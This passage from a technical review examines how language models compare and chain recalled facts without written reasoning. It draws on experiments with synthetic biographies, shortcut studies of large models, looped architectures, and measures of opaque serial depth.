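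### Models that know the facts but cannot rank them

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) report the clearest apparent counterexample in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated five biographies for each of 100,000 invented people, varying the wording and sentence order. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A 12-layer GPT-2-style model learned this text well enough to give nearly every birth date and 98% of majors when asked.

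Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on questions about whether one person was born in a later month than another or had studied a "luckier" major, with luck defined by invented scores from 0 to 99. The training questions involved at most half of the people, and the test questions used pairs from the other half. The model had therefore trained on text about the test people but never on a comparison involving them. In some runs it wrote out both values before answering, for example "October; September. No."

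A larger experiment used five million people and a 24-layer model. The table shows accuracy on people held out from the comparison questions. Where it gives a range, the results come from two versions of the model, one of which was first trained on plain questions.

| Attribute | Possible values | People in training questions | Always answering "no" | Answering directly | Writing both values first |
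|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 12 | 50,000 | 54% | 86–89% | 99% |
| Major | 100 | 50,000 | 51% | 54% | 99% |
| Day of the month | 28 | 2.5 million | 52% | 87–88% | 94–96% |
| Major | 100 | 2.5 million | 51% | 70–73% | 94–96% |

As in the original task, a model can do fairly well by knowing only one of the two values. With two possible answers and equally likely values, it would be right 75% of the time for all three attributes. The model scored clearly higher than that on months and days, so it must use both values at least some of the time. Comparison generalized to new people here, but less well than when the model wrote the values out.

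The model had more trouble comparing majors. With 50,000 people in the training questions, its direct answers were hardly better than always saying "no". The paper says this remained true with 2.5 million people, but its table gives 70–73% accuracy. That is well above chance, though no better than a model could do from one major alone. Accuracy did stay near chance, at 4% or less, on a harder question that asked for the exact difference between two luckiness scores.

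The model has trouble ranking majors even when it has learned the necessary facts. In one set of runs, half of the training questions came with the values written out. With 50,000 training people, the model then ranked majors correctly 99% of the time when it wrote them down, so it had learned both the majors and their order. It scored 55% when it had to answer directly, so learning to rank written majors did not enable it to rank majors that it had to recall without writing them down.

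The model also has trouble with questions about one person. When Allen-Zhu and Li asked for the luckiness score of a new person's major, the model answered correctly about 92% of the time without writing the major. When they asked only for the remainder after dividing that score by 5, accuracy fell to between 30% and 32%, compared with 20% for guessing. Each score belongs to a single major but each remainder is shared by 20, so a remainder gives much less information about which people share a major. A "yes" or "no" in a comparison gives even less. This may be why the model learned so little from those answers, but nobody has tested it.

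These results don't fit well with either explanation of why comparison generalizes, since both predict that the model would succeed. The model could have looked up the two majors in parallel, and its training covered the later step well, with at least 240 questions for each ordered pair of majors (calculated from the number and size of the training batches). Parallel lookup and coverage may still help, but they were not enough under this kind of training.

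### Which difference in the design matters?

Wang and colleagues mention this negative result and present their own success as evidence that an ordinary transformer can learn to compare, but they do not test why the outcomes differ. The two experiments differ in many ways, and Allen-Zhu and Li varied only a few of them.

| | Wang and colleagues | Allen-Zhu and Li | Tested for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
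| Order of training | facts and comparisons together | biographies first, comparisons later | no |
| Weights that comparisons can change | all | small adjustments to part of the model | briefly |
| New in the test | a fact about a familiar entity | a person absent from all comparisons | no |
| Share of facts or people used in comparisons | 90% | at most 50% | partly |
| Number of values | 20 | 12, 28 or 100 | partly |
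| Length of a value | one token | one or more tokens | no |
| Training on comparisons | up to 500,000 steps of 512 examples | 50,000 steps of 48 sequences | no |
| Word order | attribute, first entity, second entity | first person, attribute, second person | no |

Training on facts and comparisons together is a strong candidate. A model trained this way can store each fact in a form that comparisons can use, whereas fine-tuning has to work with facts as the model has already stored them. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, joint training greatly improved plain recall. When each person had only one biography, models that learned biographies and questions together answered over 85% of plain questions about new people, compared with 9.7% for models fine-tuned on the questions later. Allen-Zhu and Li did not try joint training on comparisons, so its effect there is a conjecture.

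When fine-tuning, Allen-Zhu and Li also made only small adjustments to the attention layers and to the vectors that represent input tokens, and left the other weights fixed. They report that changing all the weights worked even less well, which suggests that this restriction did not cause the failure, but they give no figures for those runs.

Holding out whole people cannot explain the failure by itself, because the model ranked the birth months of new people fairly well. The share of people who appear in training questions may matter more. Accuracy on birth months rose from 54% to 86% as that share grew from 2.5% to 50%. Similarly, chains with an OOD first hop worked only when a large share of facts were ID. However, Allen-Zhu and Li increased the share by adding people to the training questions, so the gain could also have come from having more examples.

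The number of values is the difference with the most direct evidence, since the same model ranked 12 months much better than 100 majors. With 50,000 training people, each month has about 4,200 people and each major only 500. But a shortage of examples is not a sufficient explanation, because in the original comparison task the model generalized with only about 45 ID entities per attribute value.

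Another difference is that a month is a single token at the start of a date, while a major such as "International Business" has several tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could often recite a full birth date but not give the year alone, as if they had to produce the month and day first. The later parts of a major may be similarly hard to use before the model has written the earlier ones. The original task avoids this problem because its values are single tokens.

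Allen-Zhu and Li may also have stopped fine-tuning too early for grokking. Wang and colleagues trained for much longer, although the difference may be smaller than it appears because each of Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning sequences may hold several questions. Wang and colleagues also used ten times as much weight decay, which can speed up grokking. Allen-Zhu and Li do not report a longer run that would show whether accuracy at ranking majors improves later in training.

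Word order is a less likely cause. Allen-Zhu and Li put the attribute between the two names, which still allows the model to look up both values in parallel.

A useful first test would be to train the model of Wang and colleagues first on all the facts and then on the comparisons. If it failed on OOD facts even after equally long training, the order of training would be the likely cause. If it succeeded, the next step would be to vary the number of values and their length in tokens.

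### A similar contrast with real places

*Grokking in the Wild* comes closer to repeating the original contrast. The researchers trained an 8-layer model of the same design from scratch on facts from 2WikiMultiHopQA and examples generated by a language model. In the comparison task, the model had to say whether two places, such as a rocky hill in Avignon and the Louvre, are in the same country. The researchers expanded 120 facts and 60 questions into 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions, which gives a φ of 8. For composition, φ was 6.25.

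| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% |

Without the added data, the same kind of model scored 59% on OOD comparisons and 3% on OOD chains. The extra questions greatly improved performance on OOD comparisons but barely improved it on OOD chains. The paper's headline figure of 95–100% applies to comparison, and the average OOD score over the two tasks is only 52%.

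The pattern matches the one Wang and colleagues found, but the comparison task is easier in some ways. It asks only whether two values are equal, so the model never has to learn that one value is higher than another. Place names can also reveal the answer, unlike the invented names in the original experiment. For example, the generated data include "Paris Louvre Museum", and a model that has learned that other places with "Paris" in their names are in France could guess the country without using the held-out fact.

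The paper also defines OOD in two ways. One definition matches the original experiment. The other requires only new combinations of entities and relations, so it could include questions that would count as ID in the original experiment. The low OOD score on chains suggests that the composition test held out facts, but the comparison score does not show which definition the comparison test used.

The published scores are the best of three runs, though the researchers say runs differed by only one or two percentage points. When the facts were given as full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short triples, OOD comparison improved only modestly. The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence that the contrast extends beyond random facts, but not a strict replication.

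### Large models and their own numbers

Researchers usually cannot tell which facts a language model trained on ordinary text has seen in comparisons, but they can check whether the model's comparisons agree with the facts it states. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The questions covered ten attributes, including river length, city population and building height.

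For each pair, the researchers asked the model to choose the entity with the higher or lower value. They used six wordings and put the names in both orders. Separately, they asked for each entity's value. Three measures summarize the results:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model gets right.
- Numerical accuracy is the share that would be right if the model simply compared the two values it states.
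- Internal consistency is the share of the model's choices that agree with those stated values, whether or not the values are correct.

Suppose a model gives the Danube's length as 2,900 km and the Rhine's as 1,200 km, but its answer to which river is longer is the Rhine. The example counts towards numerical accuracy because the two lengths are in the right order, but the answer is wrong and inconsistent with those lengths. If the model had given the Rhine's length as 3,000 km, the same answer would be consistent but still wrong.

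Numerical accuracy was clearly higher than pairwise accuracy in every model. The smallest models did barely better than chance on direct comparisons, even though the numbers they gave would often have led to the right answer. As in the biography experiments, these models could recall facts that they did not reliably use in a comparison.

Larger models made more accurate comparisons, but not always because they knew more. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models but did worse on direct comparisons. Their internal consistency was low, so the problem was mainly how they used their knowledge.

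The models relied partly on shortcuts. A model may favor the name in a certain position, the more famous entity, or the one whose name is more closely associated with words such as "longest". These clues are hard to separate from knowledge because famous mountains, for example, tend to be high. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a test set in which the entity with the higher value was also the more famous one in half of the questions. They balanced mention order, word associations and whether the model's own numbers gave the right ranking in the same way. All 16 combinations of these four conditions appeared equally often, so no clue could seem predictive just because it was correlated with another.

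They then divided the model's accuracy when a clue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the clue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the clue made no difference. If accuracy were 75% in the first case and 50% in the second, the ratio would be 1.5.

| What favored the right answer | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| Mention order | nearly 2 in the most affected model |
| The model's own numbers | up to about 1.5 in the largest models |
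| Fame | 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word associations | 1.05 to 1.15 |

Mention order was the strongest shortcut in every model. In most small and medium-sized models, it mattered more than the model's own numbers. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the entity with the higher value was in the position the model chose more often. This shortcut is less useful in the original task, because the model answers with a label such as "younger" instead of choosing one of the two names.

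For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula that used only the three shortcuts predicted choices better than the numbers the models stated. For larger models, the stated numbers were the better predictor. The largest models tended to follow their numbers when the values were far apart and the estimates were accurate and stable, while the smallest showed almost no such pattern. This explains how a larger model can compare better without having more accurate knowledge.

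Lehmann and colleagues examined only the models' outputs, so their study cannot show whether the models used a parallel circuit to make the correct comparisons. The models might also have learned some of these orderings from training texts that compared the same entities. The pairs were chosen at random, so the texts are unlikely to have compared exactly the same pairs, but they could have compared each entity with others.

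Writing out a chain of thought helped less than it did in the biography experiments. When three Qwen3 models were each given up to 1,024 tokens to do so, their pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and their consistency rose by nearly as much. The models sometimes chose an answer first and then gave numbers to support it, and sometimes used numbers that differed from the ones they gave when asked directly. Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuned models, by contrast, had been trained to always write the two correct values before the answer.

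### Fame first, then order, then the values

The shortcuts that Lehmann and colleagues found in finished models also appear one after another during training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed models as they learned to compare countries, people, films and other entities. At many points in training, the researchers tested how well three things predicted the model's choices: how often each name had appeared in the training text, which name came first in the question, and the true values being compared.

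When asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model that goes by fame picks France, which the training text for one of the models mentions about three times as often as Brazil. A model that goes by position picks whichever country comes first, or whichever comes last. Only a model that uses the areas will reliably pick Brazil. Chan and colleagues found that these strategies tended to become dominant in that order, although some models skipped one or never reached the last.

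To find out why, they trained 12-layer models with 163 million weights on ordinary text mixed with comparison sentences. When comparisons made up 0% or 0.01% of the text, the models never learned to use the values and ended up relying on position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they moved directly from relying on fame to using the values. The runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they cannot show whether the models trained on few or no comparisons would have generalized much later.

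The researchers also selected text in which all the countries appeared about equally often. The models then relied much less on fame and learned the correct comparison sooner.

Chan and colleagues tested new comparisons by leaving 20% of country pairs out of the comparison sentences. The models learned to use the values for these pairs about as well as for the others. But this is an ID test, because each country still appeared in about 170 other pairs on the same attribute. A model could learn from those comparisons that Brazil ranks near the top in area without learning the area itself as a separate fact.

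The same phases appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on ordinary text without added comparisons. The table shows the models' accuracy on country area at the end of the main training stage.

| Model size | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 61% |
| 7 billion parameters | 65% |
| 13 billion parameters | 74% |
| 32 billion parameters | 85% |

The two smaller models kept relying on position. The two larger ones learned to use the areas, although a model could reach about 75% accuracy by knowing how only one of the two countries ranks. Only the largest model clearly exceeded that level, and it did not learn every task equally well. When asked which of two universities has more students, it chose correctly in both name orders for 53% of pairs, but for another 37% it picked whichever name came first.

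This helps explain why the 8-layer model succeeded on invented facts. It had far fewer weights than OLMo-2 7B, but it trained on a narrow task with frequent comparisons and random values, so fame did not help predict the answer. Ordinary text contains fewer comparisons and has easier clues that a model can learn first. The results show that OLMo-2 7B's training did not teach it to compare, but they don't rule out that it could learn to with different training.

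### Adding facts without written steps

Stronger models can combine recalled facts without writing them down, although the best recent evidence concerns addition rather than comparison. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested leading models on questions they had to answer immediately. Some questions required chaining two facts, such as naming the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Others required adding numbers from two independent facts, such as a person's age at death and the number of symphonies a composer wrote.

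Addition resembles comparison because neither lookup depends on the result of the other. The answer is also harder to guess, since a model that has retrieved only one of the numbers can rarely give the exact sum.

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 89% | 86% |
| Add two recalled facts, then name the element with that atomic number | 36% | 7% |

On a separate set of questions that chained two facts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4, an older model, scored only 31% on these chains but still did better than Opus 4.5. Adding two facts was therefore considerably easier than using one fact to find another. The second row of the table shows that the models could usually find the sum but often failed when they had to use it for another lookup.

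Greenblatt obtained the Gemini scores by adding filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. The filler contained no useful facts but gave the model extra columns to compute in. It raised Gemini's score on two-fact chains from 46% to 60%, but its score on addition only from 87% to 89%. For the Claude scores in the table, he instead repeated the question five times. Allen-Zhu and Li had also tried adding meaningless text before the answer and saw no noticeable effect, but their models were much smaller.

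These results fit the idea that independent lookups are easier than dependent ones, but other factors could also explain them. The chains used different facts from the additions, and some of the facts may have appeared together in training. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns off its written reasoning. Greenblatt used a prompt to suppress it and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but he could not rule out hidden reasoning.

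Independent lookups also have limits. When Greenblatt asked models to add up more facts, they did better than on chains of the same length, but by less than he had expected. A similar test of comparison on current models would need to balance mention order and fame, because a model can use either as a shortcut to a correct comparison, which it cannot do for a sum.

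## What does the contrast say about serial and parallel computation inside a model?

Lookups that don't depend on each other can run in parallel, in the same layers and from the same stored facts. A lookup that depends on an earlier one has to happen in later layers, and in an ordinary transformer those layers need their own copy of the facts. A model can therefore compare more entities mostly by using more columns, while a longer chain usually needs more layers. But training can sometimes replace a chain of steps with a direct lookup, so a question that seems to require serial steps may not be computed that way inside the model.

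### Many entities or many hops

Suppose one question asks which of five people is the youngest, and another chains five facts. Both take six columns. The first needs them for five names and an attribute, and the second for a head entity and five relations. The table extends Wang and colleagues' two experiments to questions of this length, using the two-copy account of composition and assuming that all ID facts appear in every later hop.

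| | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of lookup, two facts | 1 | 2 |
| Rounds of lookup, five facts | 1 | 5 |
| Stored facts, two-fact questions | 20,000 | 78,000 |
| Stored facts, five-fact questions | 20,000 | 192,000 |

In the 8-layer model, the second hop takes about three layers. If each further hop took three more, a five-hop chain would need 17 layers.

Comparing more entities also takes more serial steps, because the model must combine all the values it finds. It could compare them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, which would take three rounds for eight people and ten for a thousand. The number of steps would still grow far more slowly than in chaining, where each hop adds a round of lookup.

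Sums of recalled numbers give some idea of how well large models run many lookups at once. When Greenblatt asked Gemini 3 Pro to add six recalled numbers without written steps, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, and the median total was 288. Most of the numbers were ages at death, atomic numbers and similar counts, so leaving one out would often change the total by more than 10. The model therefore seems to have recalled most of the numbers and then added them imprecisely. In a chain, a small error at an intermediate step makes the final answer wrong, because an age that is off by one year leads to a different Nobel Prize winner.

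### Shortcuts through long chains

Even a sequential problem doesn't always need one layer per step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. For example, a light switch has two states, on and off, and reads one symbol, a press. To find out whether the light is on after 1,000 presses, you could follow every press in order, or you could count the presses and check whether the total is even.

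For other automata, a transformer can treat each symbol as a rule that gives the next state for every current state. It can then merge neighboring rules in pairs, so 1,000 symbols take ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that such a solution exists for every automaton, and that for many of them the number of layers need not grow with the input. Trained transformers also learned shortcuts, but these were unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. Wang and colleagues see their comparison circuit as a similar parallel solution to a problem that seems sequential.

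Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, found a similar saving for chains of hops. For example, the input might list who taught whom, and the model might have to name the person eight links up from Ann.

1. In the first round, each person's column finds that person's teacher.
2. In the second, each column copies what the teacher's column found, so it now points two links up.
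3. The third round extends this to four links, and the fourth to eight.

The number of layers therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of hops. Sanford and colleagues also showed that transformers of moderate width can't use substantially fewer layers if a common conjecture about parallel computing is true.

Both results are about information in the input, while composition uses facts stored in the weights. Doubling works because every person has a column, where the model can find the next link in advance, whether or not the answer will need it. In "Ann, teacher, employer", Ann's teacher Boris has no column, so the model has nowhere to look up his employer in advance.

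In principle, the "employer" column could hold the entire relation until information about Boris arrives. In the network used by Wang and colleagues, each relation has about 200 facts, which take roughly 3,100 bits to record, or about 4 bits for each of the 768 numbers in a hidden state. That may be possible, but training on plain facts only teaches the model to get from "Boris, employer" to Carla, not from "employer" alone to a list of everyone's employers.

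### When the facts are in the text

If the facts are in the prompt, attention can retrieve them at any layer, so the upper layers don't need their own copy. Greenblatt tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 by giving it a table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model, without writing out any steps, correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

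From memory, the model answered fewer than a third of the two-hop questions correctly, although it could recall 99.7% of the single facts. It could follow a chain when tables supplied the facts, but often failed when it had to recall them. The tables also made the task easier by letting the model match identical strings at each hop.

Smaller models can fail even when the text contains every fact they need. Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, published in November 2026 with results that had been public since December 2025, covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. The test text lists three people's birth years, then says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group.

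Guessing among the three years at random is right 33.3% of the time. At their best training settings and without background text, nearly all the models scored within 5 percentage points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. A model would score 50% by following the link a quarter of the time and guessing otherwise.

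The models could all find a single stated fact, scoring at least 99.1% on a one-hop version with five birth years and no background text. The largest models have 32 layers, far more than two hops require in theory. So missing copies can't explain the failure, and a shortage of layers probably can't either. As Allen-Zhu argues, a network may be able to represent a solution that training doesn't teach it.

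These were base models, with no later training on instructions or reasoning. Opus 4.5 had such training, and Greenblatt's prompts also repeated the material, so the two results don't conflict. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training, because he thinks the skill is hard to add afterwards.

### Doing the serial work during training

Wang and colleagues' harder comparison task, which withholds Eve's and Finn's ages, looks like a search problem. Showing that Eve is younger than Finn requires finding two people who link them, such as Ann, who is 7 and older than Eve, and Dan, who is 12 and younger than Finn.

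For each attribute, an entity whose value is missing appears in about 54 training comparisons. So a single question has about 2,900 pairs of clues to consider, and each linking entity appears in more than 900 facts.

The trained model reached 99.3% accuracy without doing this search when it answered a question. Wang and colleagues found that it had already inferred most of the missing values during training, so the ordinary comparison circuit was enough.

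Training never targeted those values directly, but it favored any change that made the comparisons correct. "Eve is younger than Ann" pushes the model's stored age for Eve below 7, and another comparison may push it above 3. The search that a person would do for each question thus happened over many training steps, and the model stored the resulting value.

The clues are usually enough to determine that value. If all 20 values are equally likely, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of the 54 comparisons is "contemporary", which gives Eve's age directly. In most of the remaining cases, she has been compared with people just below and just above her age. These cases together cover about 99% of the missing values. This calculation is based on the study's design and doesn't appear in the study.

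In 2024, Wang and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in the prompt. Guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 33.3% when answering directly and 31.3% with written reasoning. Given all the facts, Gemini scored 28.7% when answering directly and 11.3% with written reasoning. Given only a relevant selection, it scored 37.3% and 12.0%. When reasoning in writing, Gemini usually concluded that the answer couldn't be determined, which counted as wrong. Both models are long out of date, so these scores are only of historical interest.

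Working out values in advance helps here because 20,000 values, one for each attribute of each entity, determine the answers to about 20 million comparisons. Random chains have no such summary. Apart from the facts themselves, there is nothing a model could store once and use for both Ann's teacher and Boris's employer.

In a matching game, a hidden summary of which items belong together can also replace a chain of names. Each set contains one item from each category, such as a dog, the color red and the number five. A person could infer "dog matches five" in two hops, from "dog matches red" and "red matches five". A model could instead learn that all three belong to set 1. To match "dog" with a number, it would then need to know only the set for "dog" and the number in that set, whichever other items the training examples had paired with "dog".

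An informal experiment trained Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million weights, on a game with six categories and eight sets. There are 30 ways to ask about one category given another. After training on 6 of them, the model couldn't answer the kinds of question left out. After 12 it could answer some, and after 24 it generalized properly. Storing each item's set and each set's items takes 96 entries, while storing every individual match takes 240.

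A simple classifier could recover the hidden set from the model's states, but it could also do so before the model had trained on the game, which weakens that evidence. The clearest sign came from a toy model trained on meaningless tokens, where the set became easier to recover as the model generalized. The author of that write-up later found a serious flaw in its tests on algebraic groups, but reports that the matching result still holds.

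### A direct link instead of two hops

Composition can also have a parallel solution if the data are simple enough. Lin and colleagues trained models only on single facts and "identity bridge" examples, in which the input "Boris" has the answer "Boris". When the data had only one first relation, modern 12-layer models answered nearly all two-hop questions, although they had never trained on a chain.

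Adding the extra examples also worked in a model too simple to perform one lookup after another. That model adds the vectors of the input tokens and multiplies the sum by a single matrix, so each token contributes a fixed score to every possible answer. This result casts doubt on the natural explanation, which is that the extra examples teach the model to treat Boris as the same entity whether he is an answer or an input.

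For "Ann, teacher, employer", the relations only favor the right type of answer, here employers. The vote for Carla has to come from Ann. According to Lin and colleagues, it arises as follows:

1. The fact "Boris, employer" teaches the model to associate "Boris" with Carla.
2. The identity example teaches it to associate "Boris" with Boris as well.
3. The fact "Ann, teacher" teaches it to associate "Ann" with Boris.
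4. Training favors solutions in which similar inputs share structure, so "Ann" also acquires Boris's association with Carla.

Lin and colleagues proved that this gives the right answer in the simple model when there is only one first relation and there are many entities. Without the identity examples, nothing in the training data links Ann to Carla more than to anyone else's employer, and the model fails.

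The direct link is not enough when Ann has many possible answers. If her teacher, neighbor and mentor each have a different employer, linking "Ann" to each employer doesn't show which one the question is about. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose from one to nine, both in the simple model and in full transformers. In the network used by Wang and colleagues, each head entity starts about 400 chains, so a single link would be of little use.

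Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy. The vectors for "Ann, teacher" and "Boris" also moved closer together, which suggests that these models relied more on the bridge entity. So the identity bridge may help by creating a shortcut and, under the right training conditions, by supporting something closer to real chaining.

Pretrained language models also show signs of the direct link. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models on single facts, then gave them prompts with the first relation missing, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". The models had become more likely to name the birthplace of the novel's author, especially where they also answered the full question correctly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined GPT-J and Llama 3 on questions of two to four hops. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, the answer can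 become readable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, which is evidence against the model always finding the bridge first. A correct answer to a two-hop question is therefore weak evidence that the model took two steps.

### A third hop in looped models

Looping removes the need for extra copies of the facts, but each dependent lookup still needs its own pass. *DiscoLoop* tested this with three-hop questions, again using two networks that share no entities. Training included all the single facts, plus 5,000 two-hop and 5,000 three-hop questions from one network. The looped models ran their layers three times, and the ordinary model had three separate sets of layers.

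| Approximate accuracy | Ordinary looped model | DiscoLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops, ID | 40% | near 100% |
| Two hops, OOD | 5% | 90% |
| Three hops, ID | low | near 100% |
| Three hops, OOD | near 0% | 65% |

The model without loops failed on both OOD tests. DiscoLoop, which passes the bridge entity to the next loop partly as a token vector, did far better but still lost accuracy with a third hop. If handovers between loops were the only source of error, and each succeeded 90% of the time, three-hop accuracy would be about 81%. Actual accuracy was lower, so the third hop seems to add difficulties beyond one more such handover.

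The researchers set the number of loops to match the longest chain in training. They did not test whether a model trained on up to three hops could answer four-hop questions if it ran a fourth loop. Success would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned a general procedure for chaining.

### How many hops current models manage

Greenblatt's January 2026 test gives the most systematic measurements of longer chains from memory, though newer models have since appeared. He chose questions on which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

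| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, Gemini's three-hop score was 18%.

That gain is surprising, because filler adds columns but no layers. Part of the explanation may be that the model uses the extra columns to do later lookups in advance. Many of the questions ask for something like the Nobel Prize winner in the year 1900 plus someone's age at death. The column above "54" in the filler could look up the winner for 1954 while other columns look up winners for other years, and the model could select the right column once it had found the age. This would turn part of the chain into parallel lookups. It can't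 be the whole explanation, though, because repeating the question helped about as much and supplies no list of numbers.

Later in 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, having them answer without any written reasoning. He puts the limit at roughly four to five hops for GPT-6 Astra and two to three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of prompts adds hops to the start of the same question, which asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one a certain capital's airport is named after.

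| Where the question starts | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The step counts treat recalling each fact as one step and counting the letters as another. The percentages come from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so they don't show how the models would do on other questions of the same length. The answer is also fairly easy to guess, because most surnames have four to nine letters and a guess among the six corresponding elements would be right about one time in six. Astra's 20% on the longest version may therefore reflect no chaining, but its scores on the shorter versions are well above chance.

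Astra may owe some of its advantage to looping, also called recurrent depth. Fortune reported in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) that Astra uses looping, though OpenAI researchers said they had limited it. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, clarified that the model's hidden serial depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's.

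Serial depth here means the length of the longest computation a model can do without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it formally and calculates upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Redwood Research, 2026) proposes a related measure that developers can calculate from a model's design and intended use before training it. Across open models, this measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. Designs that reason in hidden states instead of text could raise it sharply.

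Such measures show how many steps fit into one answer, but not which facts the model can use at each step, which can differ completely between two models of the same depth. When Kohli and colleagues compared a small looped model with an ordinary one of the same depth, only the looped model learned to answer OOD chains.

Subramani similarly hypothesizes that looping may give Astra several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, even if its total depth is close to that of older models. By his account, OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general ability. A direct test would compare large looped and unlooped models with the same depth and training data.
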